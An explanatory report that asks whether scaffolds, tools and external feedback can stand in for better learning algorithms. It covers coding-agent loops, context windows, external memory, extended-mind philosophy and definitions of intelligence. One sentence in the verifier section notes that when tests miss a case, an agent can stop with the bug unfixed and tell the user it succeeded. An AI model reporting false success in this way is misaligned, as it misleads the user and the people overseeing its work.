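# Whether scaffolding and external feedback can substitute for a more capable learning algorithm in AI systems

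## What are a scaffold, external feedback and a learning algorithm?

In AI engineering, a scaffold is the software around a model that gives it instructions, tools, memory and the results of its actions. A language model on its own only turns text into more text. Inside a scaffold, it can open files, run programs, search the web and correct its mistakes. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Externalization in LLM Agents* that many of the largest gains in reliability have come from the scaffold rather than from changes to the model.

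Some people think that a good enough loop of tools, tests and notes can substitute for a model that learns better. Others think that it only gets more use out of abilities the model already gained in training, and that lasting progress needs a better way of learning. This engineering dispute rests on an older philosophical one about whether intelligence belongs to an agent alone or to an agent together with its environment.

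Writers use these terms loosely. AISafety.info, an introductory site, calls scaffolding a "fuzzy" term and applies it to code around a language model, usually excluding anything that changes the model's internals. Many papers from 2026 call this code a harness. Some authors reserve "scaffold" for the part that developers assemble before a run begins, but Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) point out in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* that the software keeps reassembling that part during the run, so this distinction is hard to maintain.

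### A bug repair, step by step

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes one small repair from start to finish in the documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code. A user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in auth.ts, a file of code. A test is a short program that runs some of the code and compares the result with the right answer.

The scaffold combines the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools into a text, which it sends to the model. The model outputs a request to run the project's tests. It cannot run anything itself, so the scaffold executes the command, and three tests fail. The scaffold adds the failure messages to the text and sends all of it to the model again. The model now requests two files, the faulty code and the file of tests, and the scaffold adds their contents. On the third pass, the model outputs a change to the code and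 another request to run the tests. The scaffold makes the edit and runs the tests, and all three pass. On the fourth pass, the model outputs only a message telling the user that the bug is gone. The loop ends because this output contains no request for a tool.

Many repairs take more than one attempt. If the edit had been wrong, the scaffold would have added the new error message to the text, and the model would have produced its next attempt with that message in its input. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in OpenAI's coding agent. The scaffold runs the tool, appends the output and queries the model again, stopping when the model produces a plain message. The core of this loop fits in a few lines of code.

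In this repair, the model diagnosed the problem and decided what to change, while the scaffold ran the commands and kept the record. A full scaffold does more. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus the software around it, and divides the software's work into six jobs: presenting observations, choosing what goes into the model's input, running the loop, executing actions, storing files and records, and checking the work.

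The external feedback came from the second run of the tests. External feedback is information about an attempt that comes from outside the model, such as a test result, a measurement or a person's correction. The first test run and the two files also came from outside, but they weren't feedback because they described the code before the model had tried anything. A model's own judgment that its edit is sound isn't external feedback either, because it comes from the same network that may have made the mistake. *A Survey on the Feedback Mechanism of LLM-based AI Agents* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes internal from external feedback, but it puts human corrections in a separate category. This report counts them as external because whether a correction comes from a person or a compiler doesn't matter to the question of what can make up for a weak learner.

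A checker, or verifier, is anything that accepts, rejects or scores an attempt. Here the checker is the test suite, which doesn't have to be part of the scaffold. Gertler and colleagues exclude the model's weights and whatever the agent is working on, such as the codebase, from the surrounding layer. By that definition, tests that came with the project are part of the environment, and somebody had to write them. If they miss a case, the loop will stop with the bug still in place and the agent will tell the user it succeeded.

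### Weights, training and the context window

The model's weights did not change during the repair. A neural network consists of layers of simple processing units, and a weight is a number that gives the strength of one connection between two units. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by over 100 experts, describes training as a repeated process in which the network makes a mistake on an example and an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. In the first stage, pre-training, developers run a model through billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Later stages refine the model, including reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones.

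A learning algorithm is a procedure that turns experience into lasting ability. In today's models, that mainly means training. After training, a model normally has fixed weights, which do not change whatever it reads or writes while it works. According to *Memento-Skills* (2026), most agents use fixed-weight models because of the cost and complexity of constant updates. These agents can adapt only through the model's input.

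Both scaffolds and learning algorithms can use feedback. A scaffold can add a failed test to the model's input to inform the next attempt, or developers can use the same failed test as a penalty in reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights. Both sides of the dispute therefore rely on feedback, but they disagree about whether it needs to change the weights.

A model's context window is the text it can take into account at one time. Developers measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and Bolin notes that the limit covers the model's output as well as its input. During the repair, the instructions, failure messages, both files and the edit all accumulated in the window. In a long session the window fills, and the scaffold then replaces the older history with a summary. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation can be lost when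 this happens.

Within the window a model can pick up things that its training never covered. Given several examples of an invented rule, it will often apply the rule correctly to a new case. This is in-context learning, improvement that comes from material in the context window with the weights unchanged. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, show how close it can come to a change of weights. Take a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix of weights $W$. Without the examples, the preceding part of the network passes this layer a list of numbers $a$. With the examples it passes a different list, $a'$, and the layer computes $Wa'$. The same answer comes out if the input stays at $a$ and the weights become $W + \Delta W$, where, in the simplest case,

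$$\Delta W = \frac{W(a'-a)\,a^{\top}}{a^{\top}a}$$

since multiplying this $\Delta W$ by $a$ gives exactly $W(a'-a)$. Reading the examples has the effect of a small adjustment to the weights. But nothing saves the adjustment. It depends on the text in the window, and when the text goes, it goes too. Dherin and colleagues offer this as something that may help explain in-context learning, whose mechanisms they describe as still largely unknown.

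### Where an improvement can be stored

Suppose the repair revealed a fact worth keeping, for example that this project measures login times in seconds, when the programmer had assumed milliseconds. That fact could be stored in three places.

| Place | What changes | How long it lasts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present context | The text in front of the model | Until the session ends or a summary drops it | Space is short |
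| External notes or code | Files outside the model | Until someone changes or deletes them | The right file has to reach the model at the right moment |
| Weights | The numbers inside the model | Across all sessions, until further training | Changes are costly, hard to inspect and can damage other abilities |

Claude Code uses the first two. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, each session starts with a fresh context window, but the agent can write what it has learned into a notes file, and the scaffold loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of that file, whichever comes first, at the start of the next session. An external store can also hold working code. For example, a test that fails whenever someone confuses seconds with milliseconds will catch the error even if the model never sees a note about it.

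A model can use information stored in its weights without looking it up, but people can't easily find, correct or remove a single item there. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of locating a user's birthday in the weights, and cites this difficulty as one reason why most deployed agents keep their memories in outside stores.

Small improvements can sometimes be made in either the weights or the prompt. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), researchers wrote simple mappings, such as from a word to its antonym, directly into models' weights. With no examples in the prompt, the altered models did about as well as the originals did with eight. But the gains from the two methods did not add together. A single example in the prompt lowered the altered models' scores by 5 to 18 points, and it took more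 examples to restore them.

Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, compare external notes to a diary. Someone who has written a lesson down can use it only after opening the diary at the right page, while someone who has absorbed the lesson can use it anywhere. They therefore separate how well the system does with its notes from how well the model does without them. In an agent with fixed weights, performance with notes can improve for years while performance without them does not change. Much of the dispute over whether such agents need continual learning (gaining lasting new abilities during use without losing old ones) is about whether this matters if the notes are always available.

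### What a better learning algorithm would deliver

A more capable learning algorithm is one that gains more ability from less experience, retains it, and applies it to unfamiliar problems. After fixing the login bug once, a system with such an algorithm would be better at spotting mismatched units in other programs months later, without needing a saved note about the fix.

A more capable learning algorithm is different from a more capable model. Developers can run the same training procedure on a larger network with more data and get a model that knows more and reasons better but doesn't learn more efficiently from each new example. An experiment that replaces an old model with a new one may therefore show little about learning algorithms.

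Xu and colleagues put a number on "less experience" in one artificial setting. A system has to learn how $k$ concepts combine in pairs. One design stores solved pairs and shows some of them to a fixed-weight model. The alternative trains on the same pairs. Let $\alpha$ be the highest share of unseen pairs that the fixed-weight model gets right with examples in view. If the store covers $n$ of the $N$ possible pairs, overall accuracy is at most

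$$\frac{n}{N} + \left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)\alpha$$

With 100 concepts there are 4,950 pairs. If $\alpha$ is 60% and the target is 90%, the store needs about 3,700 of them. The number a suitable trained learner needs depends on the complexity of the combining rule, and can be far smaller if the rule is simple. The comparison also depends heavily on $\alpha$. A model that can work out the rule from a few examples and get 90% of new pairs right already meets the target, and stronger models should do this more often. Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that they have not tested the result on a leading model with the amount of computation held equal.

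Current training methods are weak at retention. A network tends to lose older abilities when developers keep updating it on new material, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *Always-On Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark in which these losses grew with the length of the interaction. Researchers usually measure transfer with a held-out task, one that nobody used to build or tune the system. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks the deepest shortfall is in transfer. He said in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ilya Sutskever* episode of November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

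### Three claims that people run together

The claim that scaffolding can substitute for better learning comes in three versions, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the others.

The most modest version of the claim is that a fixed-weight model with a good scaffold can match a better learner on a given task, such as repairing a particular bug. It might need twenty attempts instead of one, or someone might have to write the tests. Experiments can test this claim, and scaffolds clearly affect scores. Gertler and colleagues cite a benchmark on which one model solved 2% of the tasks in one scaffold and 12% in another.

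A much bolder version concerns open-ended growth, in which the scaffolded system must keep improving, month after month, on problems nobody prepared it for. This claim is also empirical, but success on single tasks does not establish it. New kinds of problem may come without tests like those for the login bug, and a growing collection of notes is useful only while the scaffold can still find the right one. However, the system can accumulate files and programs without any change to its weights, and no one has shown where the benefit ends. AISafety.info concludes that the limits of scaffolding are unknown.

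The remaining version holds that the ability to repair the bug belongs to the whole system of model, scaffold and tests. Zhou and colleagues partly support this view when they write that intelligence no longer sits in the model alone, but they make no claim about what minds are and treat the border between agent and environment as a design choice. A University of Virginia course page on Claude Code instead credits the model, describing the scaffold as a workspace and saying that "Claude is already smart". Both accounts can fit the same events in the repair, so a test score alone can't decide between them. Experiments that measure how much ability is lost when one part is swapped out can help, but the answer also depends on what people mean by ability. Someone can credit the whole system with the repair and still expect it to stop improving while the weights stay fixed, or credit only the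 model and still expect better files and tests to improve its results a great deal.

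## Does intelligence belong to the agent or to the agent and its environment?

Barack and Jaegle (2022) argue in *Extended Intelligence* that only an agent together with its surroundings can be intelligent, whether the agent is a human or an AI system. They call this combination an agent-in-context. In their view, people are wrong to treat a test score as a fact about the test taker alone, as they usually do. By their account, the intelligence that fixed the login bug belonged to the model, the scaffold, the tests and the code as one system.

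### The argument from dispositions

Barack and Jaegle start from the premise that intelligence is a disposition to perform tasks. A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever strikes it, and a student who is good at maths could solve problems she has never seen. They prefer this account to equating intelligence with a mechanism, because two brains, or a brain and a neural network, can work differently and do a task equally well. Dispositions also come in degrees, so a cook whose pancakes are barely edible still has a little of the disposition to make them. The premise is broad, since it requires neither understanding nor learning, and anyone who thinks intelligence is mainly an ability to learn will reject it.

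They add that an agent's performance generally does not carry over from one context to another. They imagine three people with Alzheimer's disease. One uses a notebook of directions to get around Manhattan efficiently. Another has no notebook but eventually reaches the museum he is looking for, because the streets form a regular grid and even crude wandering will get him there. A third has lost his phone in the woods and can't get back to his car. All three have the same illness, and their success depends on what is around them.

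To get from there to the agent-in-context, Barack and Jaegle need a rule for deciding which system has a disposition. They illustrate theirs with a battery, a copper wire and a bulb socket, which will light any working bulb when connected in the right way. No single part or pair of parts is enough. A battery and a socket have nothing to connect them, a wire and a socket have no source of current, and a battery and a wire have nowhere to put the bulb. The disposition to light bulbs therefore belongs to all three parts together, the smallest system that can do it. Barack and Jaegle think that an agent without its context is like the battery without the wire and the socket.

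### Is salt soluble without water?

Salt is soluble even in a dry jar. It needs water to dissolve, but we still treat solubility as a property of the salt alone. Intelligence could likewise belong to the agent alone, even if the agent needs a suitable context to show it.

Barack and Jaegle's defence of their rule relies on the link between dispositions and "if" sentences. On a simple analysis, a wire is disposed to conduct electricity exactly when it would conduct if someone connected it to a battery. The philosopher C. B. Martin gave the counterexample of a wire with a device, called a fink, that stops the current as soon as anyone connects the battery. The wire is still disposed to conduct, but the "if" sentence is false. Barack and Jaegle respond with a weaker claim. They say that a system with a disposition makes some "if" sentence true, and that people should judge the sentence by the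 system as it actually is. Ordinary wires don't have finks, so a wire with a fink is a different system.

They derive a test from this. Nothing can be its own fink, because a system that, as it stands, blocks its own response never had the disposition. So if a proposed system fails when the stimulus arrives, either it lacks the disposition or its boundary is drawn in the wrong place. The battery alone fails this test, and Barack and Jaegle say that every agent alone does too, because agents generally can't perform tasks unless various parts of their context are present.

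This does not answer the salt objection. The sentence "if this salt met water, it would dissolve" is true of the salt alone, since the water is part of the stimulus. Likewise, "if this model had a terminal and a test suite, it would repair the bug" can be true of the model alone. The treatment of conditionals doesn't specify what counts as stimulus and what counts as system. Even the battery example depends on an unexplained choice between the two. A light needs a bulb as much as a wire, but Barack and Jaegle put the wire in the system and the bulb in the stimulus.

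Barack and Jaegle acknowledge this problem with their own example. A plant has the disposition to produce oxygen and needs carbon dioxide to do it, but the carbon dioxide isn't part of the plant. They call this difficulty "profound" and concede that their test can't resolve it. As a partial answer, they add the condition that something outside the agent belongs to the intelligent system only if the task requires it and it is not also present across other types of task. A man needs oxygen to find a museum, but he also needs it to play tennis and do sums, so the condition excludes oxygen but can still include the notebook. It would also exclude the agent, which is present in every task, so they assume the agent is part of the system and ask what else to include. They don't claim that their two conditions together are either necessary or sufficient.

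The added condition has odd results. It would make water part of what is soluble, because salt needs water to dissolve but not to melt. For a coding agent, it would include the tests for the login code but exclude the terminal, which the agent uses for everything, so the most useful parts of a scaffold would be excluded first. Barack and Jaegle show that a claim about ability is incomplete until someone states the conditions, but not that the ability belongs to the conditions as well as the agent.

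### Three consequences

If intelligence does belong to the agent-in-context, Barack and Jaegle argue, then it is context-bound, task-particular and incommensurable.

They explain the first with two imaginary toolmakers. Fred is a master maker of stone axes in the Mousterian period of the Stone Age, and George pushes buttons in an automated factory in the year 3000. Fred has spent years perfecting his craft and George is often inattentive, but George's factory makes far better tools. Fred would do badly on a modern aptitude test, and George has never needed the skills that Fred's world demanded. There is no good answer to which of them is more intelligent without specifying the environment.

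Intelligence is task-particular because a change of context can change the task. A maths exam with a calculator tests different skills from the same exam without one. Intelligence is also incommensurable because no single scale ranks every agent. Suppose agent A scores 1 on one task and 0 on another, while agent B scores 0.5 on both. They tie only if we choose to weight the tasks equally. Barack and Jaegle infer that artificial general intelligence, in the strict sense of an agent that is good at tasks in general, is impossible.

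Someone who thinks that intelligence belongs to the agent can accept the first two points, because both follow from the fact that performance depends on context. The third is easy to overstate. Barack and Jaegle accept that researchers can compare agents by fixing the context and the task, as a benchmark does when it runs several models in one scaffold. If one model beat another in every scaffold and on every task that anyone tried, it would be natural to call the first more capable, even if other pairs of models could not be clearly ranked. On general intelligence, they consider an AI system that surpasses the best humans at everything humans now do. They argue that the technology needed to build it would have changed the human context too, so comparing it with people in the old context would be unfair. They may be right about the comparison, but the system would still be able to do all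 those tasks.

### Otto's notebook and its critics

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, had already made a similar case about thinking and belief. In the computer game Tetris, one of their examples, players turn falling shapes to fit a gap. Turning a shape by 90 degrees on the screen takes about 100 milliseconds, plus about 200 to select the button, while turning it in the imagination takes about 1,000. Players press the button partly to find out whether a shape will fit, which saves them from having to turn it in their heads. From such cases Clark and Chalmers draw a general rule, which philosophers call the parity principle, that a process outside the head is part of thinking if everyone would accept it as thinking had it happened inside the head.

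Clark and Chalmers apply the same reasoning to belief. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he carries everywhere. They argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she searched her memory. If the notebook had said 51st Street, Otto would have walked there instead, even with exactly the same brain.

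Few objects meet Clark and Chalmers's criteria. Otto's notebook does because he rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant, can easily get at the information, and trusts it automatically. Clark and Chalmers suggest a further condition, that Otto consciously accepted the information at some earlier time, but are less sure it is necessary for belief. They also consider the objection that real thinking must be portable, whereas anyone could take the notebook away. They answer that brains also lose abilities temporarily, during sleep or drunkenness, and that what matters is whether the information is generally available when Otto needs it. Their view is hard to reconcile with Barack and Jaegle's added condition. Clark and Chalmers count the notebook because Otto relies on it constantly, but if he relied on it for every type of task, Barack and Jaegle would have to exclude it, as they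 do oxygen.

In their reply to Clark, *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa accuse him of inferring that something is part of a thinker's mind because it interacts closely with the thinker. They illustrate the mistake with a joke in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it "was coupled to the mathematician". Nerves make muscles contract, but the release of chemicals from a nerve is not part of the contraction. They argue that deciding what belongs to a mind requires an account of what makes a process mental, and they propose that it must involve content that does not depend on convention. The words in Otto's notebook mean what they do because English speakers use them that way, whereas nobody had to agree on what his brain states would mean. Adams and Aizawa add that brains process information by different principles from notebooks and consumer electronics.

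Clark replies in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind* that much of this is a misunderstanding. The case for Otto's notebook is that it plays the role of memory, and close interaction is only one of the things that allow it to do so. In *Cognitive Spread*, Zed Adams (not Fred Adams) and Maher also deny that the main argument commits the fallacy, but they think the complaint points to a real question about when thinking spreads across a system. They answer that the system as a whole must take responsibility for the meaning of what it does. Defenders of the extended mind also point out that a whole can have a property that its parts lack. A leader needs followers, but the followers don't have to be leaders. So even if every mind needs some content that doesn't rest on convention, it doesn't follow that every part of a mind needs it. As for the different principles, we wouldn't deny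 that a Martian had a memory just because it lacked the quirks of human recall.

The accusation of a fallacy therefore misses Clark and Chalmers's main argument, but it does apply to a common inference in discussions of AI, which counts tools as part of a model's mind just because the model performs much better with them.

Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, contrasts extended cognition with a more modest view that explains most of the same facts. This view, embedded cognition, holds that thinking goes on inside the organism but depends very heavily on outside props. For example, someone looking for a friend in an otherwise empty room can scan for signs of life instead of relying on a detailed mental picture of the friend's face. Rupert grants that nobody can fully understand such a search without studying the room, but denies that this makes the room part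 of the search. Similarly, a historian can't explain the German invasion of Poland without the German economy of the 1920s, but that economy was not part of the invasion. He argues that if both views explain the evidence equally well, scientists should keep the one that requires less change to existing theory.

Defenders of extended cognition reply that the same reasoning would support the absurd claim that only a single neuron thinks and that it merely depends heavily on the rest of the brain. Scientists prefer to talk about larger networks because those explain more, and the defenders expect systems of brains and tools to prove useful for the same reason. That is a prediction about future research, and until it comes true, Rupert's view has the advantage of being more modest. Both views imply that a better notebook will improve the results, so an engineer would do the same thing under either.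 Zhou and colleagues, who argue that agents improve by moving work out of the model, remark that a shopping list does not enlarge anyone's biological memory. An embedded theorist would agree, and would still consider the list useful.

### The Chinese room

The same disagreement about parts and wholes came up earlier in a debate about whether computers can understand language. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room, using a rulebook to match incoming Chinese symbols to outgoing ones. The person produces answers that a native speaker would accept but doesn't understand the Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

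According to the systems reply, the understanding belongs to the whole system of person, rulebook and stored symbols, not to the person alone. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rulebook and leave the room. The person would then contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese. Supporters of the systems reply can say that the memorised system understands even though the person running it does not, and the two sides have never agreed on how to settle this.

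Searle's argument does not bear directly on Barack and Jaegle's thesis, because they define intelligence by performance and the room performs its task. *Conversing with a Conversational Agent* (2026) similarly argues that an exchange with a language model in which each contribution depends on the previous ones can be a real conversation, even if the model does not understand it as a human would. For example, a researcher proposes a hypothesis, the model objects, the researcher challenges the objection, and the model revises its argument.

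### Definitions that score the agent

The definitions that AI researchers cite most often mention environments too, but they give the score to the agent. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) defines the intelligence of an agent $\pi$ as

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

- $\pi$ is the agent's policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of actions and observations.
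- $\mu$ is one environment, and $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment $\mu$.
- $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, a measure of its complexity.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit.

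The result is in effect a weighted average of the agent's rewards over every possible environment, with simple environments counting most. If one environment takes 10 bits to describe and another takes 12, their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/4,096. An extra 0.1 of reward in the simpler one then raises the result as much as an extra 0.4 in the other.

Nobody can calculate this score exactly, because no procedure finds the shortest program in every case. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, point out that the measure also ignores how much computation an agent uses. The agent with the highest possible score, a theoretical construction called AIXI, would compute forever and never act. The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure program length. Barack and Jaegle would therefore say that the score measures performance on one enormous task, with a weighting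 that somebody chose.

François Chollet, an AI researcher, objected to measuring performance at all in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Developers can buy almost any level of skill at a game such as chess by building in knowledge or supplying more training data, and the skill then shows little about the system's intelligence. Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, leaving out the weights that he gives to different tasks and levels of skill,

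$$\text{intelligence} \approx \text{average over tasks of } \frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

where the average covers the tasks on which the system reaches the required skill. Generalisation difficulty is how far a task departs from what the system has already met, priors are what it knew at the start, and experience is what it has met since. If two students with the same background reach the same mark, one after ten worked examples and the other after a thousand, the first is more intelligent by this definition.

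Chollet's measure comes close to measuring what a more capable learning algorithm would improve, and scaffolds look less impressive under it. A scaffold can raise the skill a system reaches, but hand-written instructions and tests are a kind of prior, and a store of solved problems is a kind of experience. Both belong in the measure's denominator, so a scaffolded agent could become much better at repairing bugs without becoming more intelligent in Chollet's sense. Chollet argued in a 2017 essay that most human intelligence lies in civilisation rather than in individual brains, but his 2019 definition scores the system that acquires the skills.

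Under both definitions, an agent's score can change with the range of environments or tasks. It is still coherent to credit the score to the agent. A car's fuel consumption depends on the road and the weather, but manufacturers still quote it for the car, under standard conditions.

But neither definition specifies where the agent ends. In Legg and Hutter's formula, $\pi$ can be any rule for choosing actions, and adding a scaffold and a file of notes to a bare model gives a different rule. Someone who insists that intelligence belongs to the agent can therefore credit any gain from scaffolding to the agent by counting the scaffold as part of it. Barack and Jaegle's minimal definition of an agent, a policy plus the apparatus that carries it out, also allows this.

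Orseau and Ring try to remove the boundary from the mathematics. In their version the agent is a region of the environment's memory, and the environment does all the agent's computing. They define the agent's value as

$$V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the agent's code and memory at step $t$, $\pi_{<t}$ is the record of its earlier states, and $\rho$ is the probability that the environment produces the new state from that record. The function $u$ scores the history so far, $\gamma_t$ weights that step, and the last term is the value of everything still to come. The formula has no separate term for the agent's choices, because the environment computes those as well. Orseau and Ring note that the line between agent and environment may blur as soon as the two interact. Even so, they look for the best initial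 program, up to a fixed length, that a programmer could write before the interaction starts, so the credit still goes to something that existed before the environment acted on it.

### Feedback in the definition of an agent

Some definitions of agency include a feedback loop with the environment. The online essay *Feedback is central to agency* describes an agent as a device whose behaviour depends on the consequences of that behaviour, so that it steers the world towards some target across many different environments. A car with every turn programmed in advance can follow one known route on an empty road, but to cope with other traffic it needs sensors and a way to adjust. A thermostat adjusts to its environment, and so does a tree, which regrows lost limbs and shifts its roots when its water source moves, although no one has found any internal planning in trees.

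By this definition, a bare language model is not an agent, and a scaffold makes it part of one by supplying the loop. This supports the view that intelligence belongs to the whole system. It gives much weaker support to the idea that a scaffold can replace a learning algorithm, because a system can respond to feedback without getting better at its task, as a thermostat does.

### Otto as a language-model agent

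Language-model agents resemble Otto more closely than most people do, because many of them store their information in files. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes agents that consist of a language model and a set of files recording their beliefs, desires, plans and observations in ordinary English. It compares the model to the cerebral cortex, which does most of the processing. The agents in its main example live in Smallville, a simulated town, and choose what to do by observing, reflecting and planning.

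*The Library Theorem* (2026) applies the parity principle directly. It argues that a model with an indexed file system is "a different cognitive system" from the model alone, because the files do the job of a larger context window. This holds only if the model consults the files, since a model that answers from its weights alone is a closed system again. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) similarly places an agent's identity in the scaffold. A commitment to privacy, for example, can affect the agent's next action only if it is present in the scaffold's current state, such as in the instructions or a retrieved document, and not merely in storage.

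The notes file in Claude Code partly meets these standards. The part that the scaffold loads every time is as constantly available to the model as Otto's notebook is to him, but anything past the loading limit is more like a book on a shelf. The model may also read a note and fail to act on it, whereas Otto trusts his notebook automatically.

An agent can also use its surroundings as memory without deliberately keeping notes. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, 2026) reports evidence that reinforcement-learning agents can do this in spatial settings. This shows that the environment can replace some of a learner's memory, but because the agents still learn, it leaves open whether the environment can replace the learning.

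Other recent work focuses more on what people mean by "an AI" than on where thinking happens. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that studies of AI cognition examine different units, and that an ability missing from a model can appear in the system around it. In one example, added reasoning and checking steps turned failed coordination in Hanabi, a cooperative card game, into reasonable play. *How to Count AIs* (2026) observes that a single conversation may run on a shifting set of processors on several continents, and suggests telling agents apart by psychological features rather than by hardware. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) objects that everyday speech treats a model, a context window, a database and a set of tools as one "AI" with a pronoun. If that is right, some of the dispute over whether "the AI" is intelligent comes from people using the same word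 for different systems.

Clark returned to the subject in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), which is about human minds that use AI as a tool. Unlike a fixed-weight model, people can keep learning while they use their tools. In the 1998 paper, Clark and Chalmers suggested that a child's brain develops around the language and instruments it grows up with, and learns to play its part in the larger system. Otto is a closer match for a fixed-weight model, since he struggles to retain anything new and depends on what he has written down. He copes because he learned to read, walk around a city and use a notebook before he fell ill, much as a model acquires its abilities in training. His case gives some reason to think that notes can substitute for a memory of facts, but no reason to think that they could have taught him to read.

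## What does human culture show about brains and their surroundings?

Otto could read because other people had invented writing and someone taught it to him. Most human abilities likewise depend on what other people have invented and taught. Someone who lived 10,000 years ago had much the same kind of brain as people have today but could not have become an engineer. A chimpanzee can't become one even if it lives among engineers today. Both facts matter to the dispute over scaffolds, and in 2017 two writers on AI drew opposite conclusions from them.

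### Chollet's argument and Yudkowsky's reply

In *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), François Chollet argued against the idea that an AI slightly better than people at designing AI would start a chain of ever better versions that left humanity far behind. He thought this idea assumed that a designer could increase intelligence by improving the brain alone. In his view, intelligence is situational, meaning that it depends on a body, an upbringing, a culture and a set of problems. A gifted person 10,000 years ago probably spoke one language with fewer than 5,000 words, never learned to read and met few intellectual challenges. Children who grow up in the wild don't develop human intelligence and can't acquire language when they return. People with exceptionally high IQs rarely solve the world's outstanding problems. Chollet concluded that most human intelligence lies outside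 the brain, in books, tools, science and other people, and that these would limit what a better brain could achieve, just as slower machines limit the benefit of a faster conveyor belt in a factory.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, answered Chollet passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He repeatedly asks why Chollet's arguments don't also prove that people can't be much more capable than chimpanzees. A chimpanzee's brain is also part of a larger system, yet people build rockets and even the cleverest chimpanzees don't. He argues that all human brains share nearly the same design, so the careers of geniuses show little about what a very different brain could achieve. On children who grow up in the wild, he replies that the visual part of the brain also develops poorly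 without light, but nobody concludes that light contains the instructions for seeing. Evolution can rely on anything the environment always supplies, including other people.

Chollet also denied that general intelligence exists. He cited the no-free-lunch theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats random guessing across all possible problems. Yudkowsky accepts the theorem but thinks it irrelevant, because it gives equal weight to worlds without any patterns, and ours is full of them. His example is a rule for predicting the tosses of a coin that may be biased. After $M$ heads and $N$ tails, Laplace's rule of succession gives

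$$P(\text{next toss is heads}) = \frac{M+1}{M+N+2}$$

After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of 151/227, or about 67%. A rule that always gives heads a 73% chance is ideal for one coin and poor for most others, whereas Laplace's rule can learn the bias of any coin. But if the tosses repeat heads, tails, tails, Laplace's rule settles on a probability of one third for heads, while a person soon predicts every toss. One learner can therefore be more general than another in the world we live in, even if neither is good at everything. Feedback from a million more tosses would not help Laplace's rule find the pattern, because it uses only the totals of heads and tails and ignores their order.

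Yudkowsky also uses the example of the board game Go. Human players learn from a vast record of past games and from stronger opponents. AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, started with no human games and surpassed the best players after three days of playing against itself. Yudkowsky sees no reason why science should be different, since humanity had nobody else to learn from either. Steven Byrnes's imagined group of geniuses sealed off from the world rests on the same idea. *Limits to Learning*, an essay similar to Chollet's, objects that a Go program can generate unlimited practice games, while most of reality has no such simulator. That is a good reason not to generalise from Go. AlphaGo Zero also changed its weights as it played, so it is an example of a learning algorithm with plentiful feedback rather than a scaffold around a fixed model.

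### Two true comparisons

Chollet and Yudkowsky each change one thing and hold the other roughly constant.

| | With modern technology and schooling | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Human brain | Can learn to build rockets | Can learn to make bows |
| Chimpanzee brain | Can't learn to do either | Can't learn to do either |

Chollet compares the two entries in the top row. A forager and an engineer have similar brains, so the difference in what they can build must come from their surroundings. Yudkowsky compares the entries in the left-hand column, where the surroundings are the same and the brains differ. Both comparisons are correct and compatible, because building a rocket takes both a human brain and a technological culture. When a result needs two causes together, there is no natural way to say how much of it is due to each.

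The measured effects of brains and surroundings also depend on which cases a study compares. Brains vary little from person to person, while human surroundings vary enormously, so a study of people alone will find that surroundings matter most, but adding chimpanzees reverses the result. Likewise, testing one AI model in many scaffolds will make scaffolds look important, and testing many models in one scaffold will make models look important.

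### Toddlers and apes

Comparing chimpanzees with humans would be fairest if the chimpanzees had a human upbringing. Psychologists in the twentieth century raised a few chimpanzees in their own homes, and none learned to talk as children do. Yudkowsky doesn't mention these cases and argues from the general gap between the species.

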